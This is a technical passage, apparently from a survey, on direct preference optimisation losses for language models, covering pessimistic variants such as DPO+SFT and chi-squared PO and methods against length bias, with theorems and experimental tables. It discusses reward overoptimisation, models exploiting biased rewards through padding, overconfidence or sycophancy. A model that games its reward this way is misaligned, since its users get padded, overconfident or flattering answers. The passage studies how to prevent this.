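Single-policy coverage controls the first bracket. The middle bracket is at most zero if the learner maximises $\hat J$. Overoptimisation enters through the last bracket, which measures how much the learned reward overestimates the learned policy's value. Training favours policies whose value is overestimated, and $\hat\pi$ could be any policy in the class, so bounding this bracket normally requires all-policy coverage. A pessimistic learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty large enough to offset the last bracket, so the bound needs only coverage of $\pi^*$.

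Theorists therefore treat a bound that depends on single-policy coverage as evidence that a loss limits overoptimisation. In the example, such a bound replaces the coefficient of 1,000 with 2. Because the error scales with $\sqrt{C/n}$, this cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of 500. The bound also means that, with enough data, the learned policy can't be much worse than the reference policy, whose own coefficient is 1.

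The protection is strongest when the target policy is close to the starting model, because the coefficient applies to whole responses and so multiplies across tokens. If the coefficient is 1.05 per token and the tokens are independent, the coefficient for the whole response is 131 at 100 tokens and about 39 billion at 500.

### Imitating the preferred responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game. The learner proposes a policy, and an adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but makes the policy look bad:

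$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline policy, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the data, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the adversary gives to lowering the policy's value. The baseline is needed because labels only reveal differences in reward. No label involves C, so if the policy favours C, the adversary can lower C's reward without raising the loss. It can't lower A's reward relative to B's without contradicting the label. The learner therefore does best to avoid C.

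Solving this game directly would mean finding a new adversary for every policy. Liu and colleagues reverse the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response to a reward is the familiar $\pi_r$ from the DPO derivation, and its penalised value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains to minimise is $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y_0)] + \mathcal{L}(r)$. Writing $r(x,y_0)$ in terms of $\pi_r$ cancels the normalising term, and apart from a constant the result is

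$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+SFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_0}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline responses are the winners in the data, the added term is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them, which is why the loss is called DPO+SFT. The term adds a constant $\eta$ to the winner's weight in the gradient and does not change the loser's. Chen and colleagues also include a term of this kind in DPO-COV, their loss designed to address label errors, overoptimisation and length bias together.

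The three policies with the same DPO loss of 0.605 gave A probabilities of 80%, 50% and 8%. With $\eta\beta = 0.1$, their losses become 0.627, 0.674 and 0.857, so the third policy, which answers with C 91% of the time, now has the highest loss. However, both parts of the loss keep falling as A's probability approaches 100%, even though only one comparison favours A. If that comparison is mislabelled, the new term makes the policy imitate the worse response.

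For the game in its original order, Liu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class. $C$ is a version of single-policy coverage that compares reward errors on the target's responses with errors on the pairs in the data. The bound applies to the DPO+SFT loss only if reversing the order of the game doesn't change its solution. This holds if the class of reward functions is *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

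### Replacing the logarithm

The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence is half the average of $(z-1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses, where $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$, where $C^\pi$ is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues add it to the RLHF objective as a second penalty, alongside the KL divergence and with the same $\beta$.

Setting the derivative of the new objective with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

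$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z) + \lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula just as $\log Z(x)$ did. The resulting method, $\chi$PO, is DPO with $z + \log z$ in place of $\log z$. The logarithm has to stay because a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula breaks down. Any positive weight on it is enough for the proof.

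The table shows how far a response's probability must move from its reference value to give a certain implicit reward.

| Implicit reward | Probability ratio under DPO | Probability ratio under $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|
| $-5\beta$ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| $\beta$ | 2.7 | 1 |
| $5\beta$ | 148 | 3.7 |
| $10\beta$ | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| $20\beta$ | 485 million | 17 |

The two methods lower probabilities in almost the same way, but $\chi$PO raises them far less. With rewards between 0 and $R$, its optimal policy makes a response at most $1 + R/\beta$ times as probable as under the reference policy, whereas the limit for DPO is $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose C has a reference probability of 0.1%, and the learned reward wrongly gives it 1 and every other response 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy gives C a probability of 96%, and $\chi$PO's gives it less than 1%. $\chi$PO's limit, here 11 times the reference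 probability, doesn't constrain a response that starts at 10%, but a large dataset from the reference policy will almost always include a response that common.

### The theorem for $\chi$PO

The proof turns on the last of the three brackets, the overrating of the learned policy. It is at most $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon$, and the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

$$\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^{\hat\pi} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

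The $\chi^2$ penalty cancels the part that grows with $C^{\hat\pi}$. What remains doesn't depend on how badly the data cover the learned policy. A KL penalty can't do the same job because coverage can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues conclude that, with a well-chosen $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

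where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ bounds the difference between any two implicit rewards for the same prompt. The best $\beta$ depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know. A choice that ignores it still gives a guarantee, with $C^{\pi^*}$ in place of its square root.

$V$ is a concern because $z$ has no upper limit, so a few extreme ratios can dominate the loss. Huang and colleagues therefore clip the margin to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$. The optimal policy never needs a margin outside this range, so clipping does not affect it. But a clipped pair has no gradient, so if the policy ranks a pair wrongly by more than $2R$, training on that pair no longer corrects the error.

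The bound shows how the error scales but is too loose to estimate the actual error. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V = 2$, a coverage coefficient of 2 and a tiny policy class ($\log(|\Pi|/\delta) = 10$), the bound computed with the constants in the full proof only drops below 1, the largest possible gap, at about 20 million pairs.

A method that uses an explicit reward model can have the same protection. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage method that fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it under a smoothed $\chi^2$ penalty. Its bound depends on single-policy coverage in the same way but doesn't include $V$, because developers can limit the reward model's output.

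### A case that separates the two methods

Huang and colleagues construct a problem that shows why DPO+SFT needs convexity. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, P and Q, have true rewards of 1 and 0, and a common, poor response has a reward of 0. The learner is limited to two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of P and Q.

With 100 pairs, the reference policy gives the safe response 50% of the time, P and Q 0.5% each, and the poor response 49%. About 13% of datasets then contain neither P nor Q. Both reward functions fit such data equally well, so the learner may pick the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.1$, this leads to the following policies:

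| Policy | Safe response | Q | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO or DPO+SFT | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| $\chi$PO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

The supervised term makes no difference here because the two candidate policies give the same probability to every response in the data. DPO lowers the probability of the safe response, the best one that annotators saw, so the example also reproduces likelihood displacement.

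Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases DPO's average reward to 0.42. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large $\beta$ hurts performance, and prove that in such problems DPO+SFT's error can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$ under any settings, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of pairs. $\chi$PO's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it requires four times as many pairs.

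If the class also included the average of the two reward functions, which gives P and Q 0.5 each, DPO+SFT would select it and give the safe response 97% of the time. Neural networks don't form a convex class, because there may be no network of the same size that matches the average of two others. But a large network can probably get close to many such averages, and a class of only two reward functions is an extreme case. The counterexample shows that the proof doesn't cover language models, but it doesn't show that DPO+SFT fails on them.

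### No reward, no guarantee

Everything so far assumes that preferences come from a reward. People may instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward can produce. The usual goal is then a *minimax winner*, a policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible.

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a minimax winner. They construct two problems that produce the same kind of data, and in each, some minimax winner has a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Yet whatever the algorithm and however many pairs it sees, the learned policy in at least one of the problems loses to some rival at least about 53% of the time, averaged over datasets. The learner can't tell that a policy is hard to beat without knowing how it fares against rivals, including those missing from the data.

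A version of $\chi$PO that repeatedly trains against its own current policy avoids this problem under a stronger condition. For every policy, there must be a strong opponent that the data cover well. This condition is still weaker than requiring the data to cover all policies.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Both theorems contain factors that grow exponentially with the reward range $R$. In $\chi$PO's bound, $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 for a range of 1, about 400 for 3 and 22,000 for 5, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of this factor. These factors arise because labels carry little information about large reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels favour the higher-reward response more than 99% of the time whether the gap is 5 or 6, so telling the two gaps apart takes many labels. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

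The theorem for DPO+SFT also assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one, and the theorem for $\chi$PO assumes that the class of policies contains the exact optimum under the combined penalty. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, and the theorems don't quantify how much a small violation weakens the guarantees.

The assumption that $\chi$PO's pairs come from the reference policy is the one most clearly at odds with practice. It fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come partly from other companies' models. The ratio $z$ then no longer indicates how rare a response is in the data. A response that the reference policy gives half the time may never appear in the dataset, yet a policy that always gives it has a ratio of only 2 and receives almost no penalty. $\chi$PO could use the true source's probabilities instead, but companies usually don't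 disclose them. The usual fine-tuning on the winners only partly makes up for this. PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, is meant to work without knowing the source's probabilities.

DPO+SFT does better in this respect because its theorem defines coverage relative to whatever source produced the pairs, and the winning responses can serve as the baseline even if their probabilities are unknown. But the theorem still assumes convexity, and its bound includes the KL divergence between the target and the reference policy, which can be large if the target's responses resemble those of a much stronger model.

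### Results in training

Huang and colleagues compared $\chi$PO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries of 512 posts against the summaries in the dataset. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
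| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At a standard setting, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass, the differences between the methods are within the margin of error. $\chi$PO tolerates bad settings better, especially when $\beta$ is very small. It still loses eight points between the second and fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it. Carefully tuned DPO performs almost as well as $\chi$PO on this task.

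These runs also test the theorem only loosely. The ratio $z$ made training unstable, so in most runs Huang and colleagues appear to have replaced it with its fourth root, which penalises large ratios much less. With the same weight on the logarithm, an implicit reward of $10\beta$ then corresponds to a ratio of about 320 instead of 7.9. They say that a similar proof covers this version, at a slower rate, but don't write it out. They also searched over two settings that DPO doesn't have.

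Liu and colleagues tested DPO+SFT on two models with about seven billion parameters, one from Mistral trained on UltraFeedback and one from Google's Gemma family trained on a smaller mixture of preference data. GPT-4 rated DPO+SFT's responses better than DPO's 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each test used only 150 prompts, so the standard error is about four percentage points and neither result is convincing alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts, the two methods compared as follows.

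| Model | Measure | DPO+SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Win rate | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| Mistral | Length-controlled win rate | 23.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemma | Win rate | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Gemma | Length-controlled win rate | 15.5% | 15.4% |

The Mistral model improved, though adjusting for length removes part of the gain. The Gemma model barely changed. In a separate experiment with the Gemma model, DPO+SFT solved 49.9% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% for the reference policy. DPO+SFT matched DPO on one coding test and did slightly better on a harder version.

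Liu and colleagues offer as direct evidence that the method reduces overoptimisation the fact that winning responses keep a notably higher probability during training than under DPO. This is a weak test because the added term rewards that higher probability, and especially because the Command R models did best when winning responses had intermediate probabilities. Tracking response quality as training continues, as Huang and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

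### Using ratings as well as labels

Some datasets record how good each response is as well as which one won. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use the difference between the two ratings, $\Delta$, in two ways. Their first loss, RDPO, comes from adding the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\Big),$$

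where $m$ is the margin and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. Their other loss, ML-RDPO, treats the rating gap as a noisy measurement of the true reward gap with variance $\nu$, and adds $(\Delta - m)^2/(2\nu)$ to the DPO loss. This gives each pair a finite target even if it has only one label. With a rating gap of 1 and $\nu = 1$, the margin settles at 1.23.

Accurate ratings remove an exponential factor from DPO's squared error bound. In the analysis of ML-RDPO, DPO's bound contains a term of order $e^R R^2$, which ML-RDPO replaces with $R^2 + \nu$ when that is smaller. With $R = 5$ and a small $\nu$, this reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of nearly 150.

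Ratings alone don't prevent overoptimisation, because they only cover responses in the data, and both bounds still require all-policy coverage. Viano and colleagues prove that adding a $\chi^2$ penalty weakens this requirement to single-policy coverage, again if the pairs come from the reference policy. They also report that the penalty can make training numerically unstable. Huang and colleagues softened their own penalty for the same reason.

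In experiments with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons with other methods and came second or third in the rest. Viano and colleagues also swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs. As more were swapped, RDPO's performance fell quickly if it gave the ratings a lot of weight ($\beta_1 = 1/40$) and hardly at all if it gave them less ($\beta_1 = 1/10$). ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. In UltraFeedback, however, GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and the labels, which conflicts with ML-RDPO's assumption that their errors are independent. Someone building a new dataset would have to pay for ratings separately, and people's ratings tend to be noisier than their choices between two responses.

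## Why do trained models write longer answers, and what can the loss do about it?

Pessimism protects a policy from responses that the data cover poorly, but not from labels that favour a trait with little connection to quality. The best-known such trait is length. Three things push a trained model towards long answers: judges who prefer them, training that amplifies a small difference in the data, and a loss that sums log-ratios over tokens.

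### Judges who prefer length

People often rate a fluent, well-formatted answer highly even when it is less helpful, and automated judges do the same. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 compared several models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The correlation between a model's win rate and the average number of different tokens in its answers was 0.96. Part of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality, because better models may also give more information.

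*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives clearer evidence by comparing its method with CPO, a rival whose answers were about 50% longer on average. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, CPO scored 22.6% to SimPO's 21.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that made no adjustment for length, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was only 23.8% to SimPO's 32.1%.

If the same judge also labels the training pairs, the model learns the padding that the evaluation then rewards.

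### A small difference that grows in training

The labels can have only a slight bias towards longer answers. In the HH-RLHF dialogues, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. But when Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on each dataset with DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

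They explain this as a form of overoptimisation. DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policies' own answers.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The log-ratios of a policy's own tokens average to a KL divergence, which is never negative, and the implicit reward sums them over the whole answer. Longer answers from the policy therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training has taught it nothing about length. It is harder to explain the doubling in length this way.

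### A sum over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the loss, as well as the data, makes trained models write longer answers. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so doubling the response's length doubles its log-ratio if the average per token stays the same. The table shows how this changes the margin at $\beta = 0.1$.

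| Log-ratios at equal length | Margin at equal length | Winner twice as long | Loser twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner +15, loser +5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Winner −5, loser −15 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the case Lu and colleagues describe, the margin is too large for a long winner and too small for a short one. A larger margin lowers a pair's gradient weight, from 0.269 at a margin of 1 to 0.076 at 2.5, which counts against their conclusion that DPO learns more from long winners. The second row supports their conclusion better. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and a long winner's margin is then too small, which raises the pair's weight to 0.378. Long responses also contribute more tokens to each gradient step.

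DPO's derivation is correct to sum over tokens. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, the margin converges to the true reward gap regardless of response length. The sum can only distort training that stops before that point, as all real training does.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for the longer answers in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. A long response has a tiny probability, and DPO's loss is more sensitive to changes in small probabilities than in large ones. They infer that training mostly changes the probability of the longer response, raising it if that response won and lowering it if it lost. Lowering the probability of a long response doesn't necessarily make short ones more likely, so the net effect is longer answers.

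This argument is weak because the difference in steepness comes from measuring probabilities instead of their logs. In DPO's gradient, the log-probabilities of the two responses have equal and opposite weights, whatever their lengths.

### Charging for each token

Length-regularised DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, puts a price $\alpha$ on every token. The policy maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, minus the usual KL penalty. The DPO derivation works as before with the reduced reward in place of $r$, and rearranging the optimal policy gives

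$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the length term does not. With $m$ as the margin, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

If the winner is longer, the added term is positive and length accounts for part of the preference, so training on the pair changes the model less. A pair with a shorter winner changes it more. The table shows the effect of a 100-token difference. The final margins assume a true reward gap of 1 and unlimited labels.

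| | No penalty | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at start, winner longer | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| Weight at start, winner shorter | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Final margin, better response longer | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Final margin, better response shorter | 1 | 2 | 6 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra 100 tokens cancel the reward gap, and the policy learns no preference between the two responses. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it learns to prefer the worse one. The effect also depends on $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 100 extra tokens make a response about 22,000 times less probable than it would be without the penalty.

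The penalty addresses the preference for length in the labels, and so also limits its growth in training. It does not change the sum over tokens. If judges reward each token with a fixed bonus, setting $\alpha$ equal to that bonus removes the bias exactly. But nobody knows the size of the bonus, and real judges may not reward every token equally. Chen and colleagues build a penalty of this kind into DPO-COV.

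In experiments by Park and colleagues, the penalty shortened answers until they were only slightly longer than the starting model's. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred responses in the data. The penalty slightly raised win rates on dialogue and slightly lowered them on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result if GPT-4 favours longer answers, because that bias would have counted against the shortened ones.

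The main reported gains from the length penalty, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, come from comparing runs whose answers had similar lengths. Without the penalty, keeping answers short required $\beta = 0.5$, which also stopped the model from learning much else. The comparison shows that a length penalty is a better way to limit length than a large $\beta$, but not that the penalty improves ordinary DPO by 20%.

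On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers had already almost doubled in length. The run with a length penalty kept improving over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Padding may therefore explain some of DPO's early peak, but not all of it, since Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar peak even with a length penalty.

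### Averaging over tokens

SimPO changes the reward itself. It uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token response has a total of −50 and a 200-token response has a total of −100, but both have the same average. The constant $\gamma$ is a target for the gap between the two rewards. With $\beta = 2$ and averages of −0.6 for the winner and −1.0 for the loser, the gap is 0.8. If $\gamma = 1$, this falls short of the target, so the pair still has a weight of 0.55. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, much larger than in DPO, because an average is much smaller in magnitude than a sum.

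SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which addresses the length bias caused by the sum. It does not correct biased labels, so if a judge favours long answers, the model is still trained to prefer them.

Averaging the log-probability over tokens is essential when the loss has no reference policy. Without averaging, the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the win rate less, to 16.8%. The rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's correlation is lower than the unaveraged version's because dividing by the reference policy's probability removes part of the effect of length.

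These correlations do not result in shorter answers. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. SimPO's higher win rates are therefore stronger evidence of better answers than of length control.

SimPO drops the reference policy, which cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with the usual implementation of DPO. This also removes the only term in the loss that ties the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed fairly close anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied data, but they accept that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse. The proofs for $\chi$PO and DPO+SFT don't cover SimPO.

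*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) criticises SimPO for not preventing likelihood displacement. The paper's loss, LMPO, adds a term that limits the displacement, and it performs about as well as SimPO.

### Sampling equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, Lu and colleagues' method, keeps the reference policy. If the winner has 200 tokens and the loser 100, it sums the log-ratios of 100 randomly chosen tokens from the winner and compares the total with the loser's. This brings the margin back to 1 on average in every case in the table of doubled lengths.

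Like SimPO, SamPO addresses only the sum over tokens. On average, it gives the same result as multiplying each response's mean log-ratio by the length of the shorter response. Lu and colleagues also considered a version based on averages, but rejected it because averaging hides the variation between tokens. Sampling preserves that variation but adds some noise.

### Discounting the extra tokens

LD-DPO, proposed by Liu, Bai and colleagues, gives full weight to every token up to the length of the shorter response. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a constant between 0 and 1, here called $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a 300-token winner paired with a 200-token loser has a total weight of 250 tokens. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\kappa = 0$ ignores everything after the 200th token.

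In LD-DPO, $\kappa$ shrinks the contribution of useful content and mere length in the extra tokens together. It is meant to separate the two, but nothing in the loss distinguishes a helpful final paragraph from padding. LD-DPO mainly addresses the length bias that comes from summing over tokens. It also somewhat weakens the influence of biased labels, because the policy learns less from the extra tokens in a long preferred answer.

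A further experiment by Liu, Bai and colleagues casts doubt on the theory behind the method, that long answers come mainly from the promotion of long winners. Applying the discount only to winners shortened the average answer by 41 tokens, and applying it only to losers shortened it by 42, so long losers seem to matter just as much.

### The methods side by side

Liu, Bai and colleagues compared all four methods after training on UltraFeedback. The table shows results for the three models that were already instruction-tuned, giving length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with average tokens per answer in brackets.

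| Method | Llama 2 (13B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.5% (452) | 38.3% (326) | 34.1% (373) |
| DPO | 25.5% (487) | 40.2% (393) | 35.6% (437) |
| Length-regularised DPO | 26.3% (461) | 41.1% (318) | 38.9% (365) |
| SimPO | 26.4% (471) | 39.1% (374) | 35.1% (430) |
| SamPO | 26.1% (484) | 40.8% (368) | 37.1% (399) |
| LD-DPO | 28.2% (449) | 44.0% (308) | 40.9% (356) |

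LD-DPO had the highest win rate and the shortest answers on all three. Its abstract reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's, though individual results in the paper range from 6% to 39%. The per-token penalty gave the second-shortest answers. SimPO and SamPO, which correct only the sum, shortened answers much less. This suggests that the sum is not the main cause of long answers.

The ranking by quality is less reliable because the LD-DPO paper tried ten values of $\kappa$ and apparently chose among them by benchmark results, but lists only one setting for each of the other length controls. For length-regularised DPO, that setting was $\alpha = 0.05$, at which a 100-token difference in length outweighs almost any preference.

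SimPO's results show how much such choices matter. SimPO trails DPO by 1.1 points in the table, but Meng and colleagues report a 4.4-point lead for the same Llama 3 model (44.7% against 40.3%). They tuned each method thoroughly and trained on new responses from the model itself. Each paper's own method ranks first in its results. The models also date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

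### Some prompts deserve long answers

A fixed penalty per token is the same for a yes-or-no question as for a request for a proof. Suppose a correct proof takes 300 tokens and a flawed shortcut takes 100. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty on the correct proof is larger by 2, so the policy learns to prefer the shortcut unless the correct proof's true reward is more than 2 higher.

The LD-DPO results support this objection. Answers got shorter as $\kappa$ fell, but quality was best at intermediate values, from 0.3 for Llama 2 to 0.6 for Qwen2. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra text reflects real preferences that a model needs to learn.

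Anyone who adds a length penalty has to decide how strong to make it, and preference labels can't settle this. Long answers may win more often because they are more complete or because the judge prefers length, and the same labels can fit both explanations. Comparing answers with the same content at different lengths would help to separate the two. SimPO and SamPO are less exposed to this problem because they don't penalise length directly.

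### Can the pressure move to another bias?

Even a well-chosen penalty may have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressing one bias in a reward can make a policy exploit another, correlated bias. For instance, a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models tend to give high scores to the more confident text that remains.

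They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO, and subtracting a length penalty from a reward model's scores. They did four training runs for each penalty strength.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

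Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the drop in factual accuracy. Whether it did so by shifting pressure from length to confidence is less clear. The rise in confidence is small next to the drop in accuracy, and short answers may leave out facts or useful reasoning.

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Among about 14,000 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

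Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses can't show whether a correction has worked, even if the true reward is known. Their proof varies only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. The test scores are therefore the same in every case, but optimising the corrected reward improves the policy in some cases and harms it in others. A developer therefore has to measure quality, and traits other than length, in answers the optimised policy produces.

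The theory applies most directly to length-regularised DPO, whose exact optimum is the policy that reinforcement learning would reach with the same reward, per-token length penalty and $\beta$. SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO change how the loss counts tokens instead of subtracting a term from a reward, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

The experiments carry over less well to offline DPO. Lamparth and colleagues tested GRPO and *best-of-N* selection, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods search for answers that the reward model overrates, whereas offline DPO never scores new answers during training. The pressure towards overrated answers may therefore be weaker in DPO, although it can still drift towards answers missing from its data.

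Some evidence counts against a general loss of accuracy. Lu and colleagues report that SamPO improved on DPO across five benchmarks with fixed answers, including tests of maths and truthfulness. Liu, Bai and colleagues report better reasoning with LD-DPO. Neither result rules out a shift towards overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning, including the one on length-regularised DPO, and found none that measured confidence in the trained policy's own answers.

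## Can one loss handle wrong labels, overoptimisation and length bias together?

The corrections for the three faults change different parts of the DPO loss, so a developer can use all of them together. Chen and colleagues' method, DPO-COV (for corruption, overoptimisation and verbosity), combines the noise terms of R3M, the supervised term of DPO+SFT and the per-token penalty of length-regularised DPO. They also derive these terms from a single objective and bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

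### From one objective to one loss

The derivation starts from RLHF-COV, which still has an explicit reward function $r$. It fits that function together with a noise term $\delta_i$ for each of the $n$ pairs and a policy $\pi$:

$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[-\log\sigma(r_i^w-r_i^l+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\big]+\eta\,V(\pi,r)\Big\}.$$

Here $r_i^w$ and $r_i^l$ are the rewards of the winner and the loser in pair $i$, and

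$$V(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\omega|y|\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)-\omega|y_0|\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

compares the policy's responses $y$ with responses $y_0$ from a baseline policy, at a price of $\omega$ per token. The sum over pairs measures how well the reward fits the labels. The term with $\eta$ adds the same pessimism as in the game behind DPO+SFT.

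Three steps turn this into a loss for the policy alone. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the same as in length-regularised DPO, and the best noise term is R3M's, $\delta_i=\max\{0,\,\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-(r_i^w-r_i^l)\}$. Finally, as in the derivation of DPO+SFT, $V$ reduces to $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(y_0\mid x)]$ plus a constant. The length penalties cancel in this step. With the recorded winners as the baseline responses, the loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

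$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\omega(|y_w|-|y_l|)+\delta\big)+\lambda\delta-\beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that a policy minimises the average of this loss exactly when it is part of a solution to RLHF-COV. Training takes about as much compute as DPO, since there is still only one network to train.

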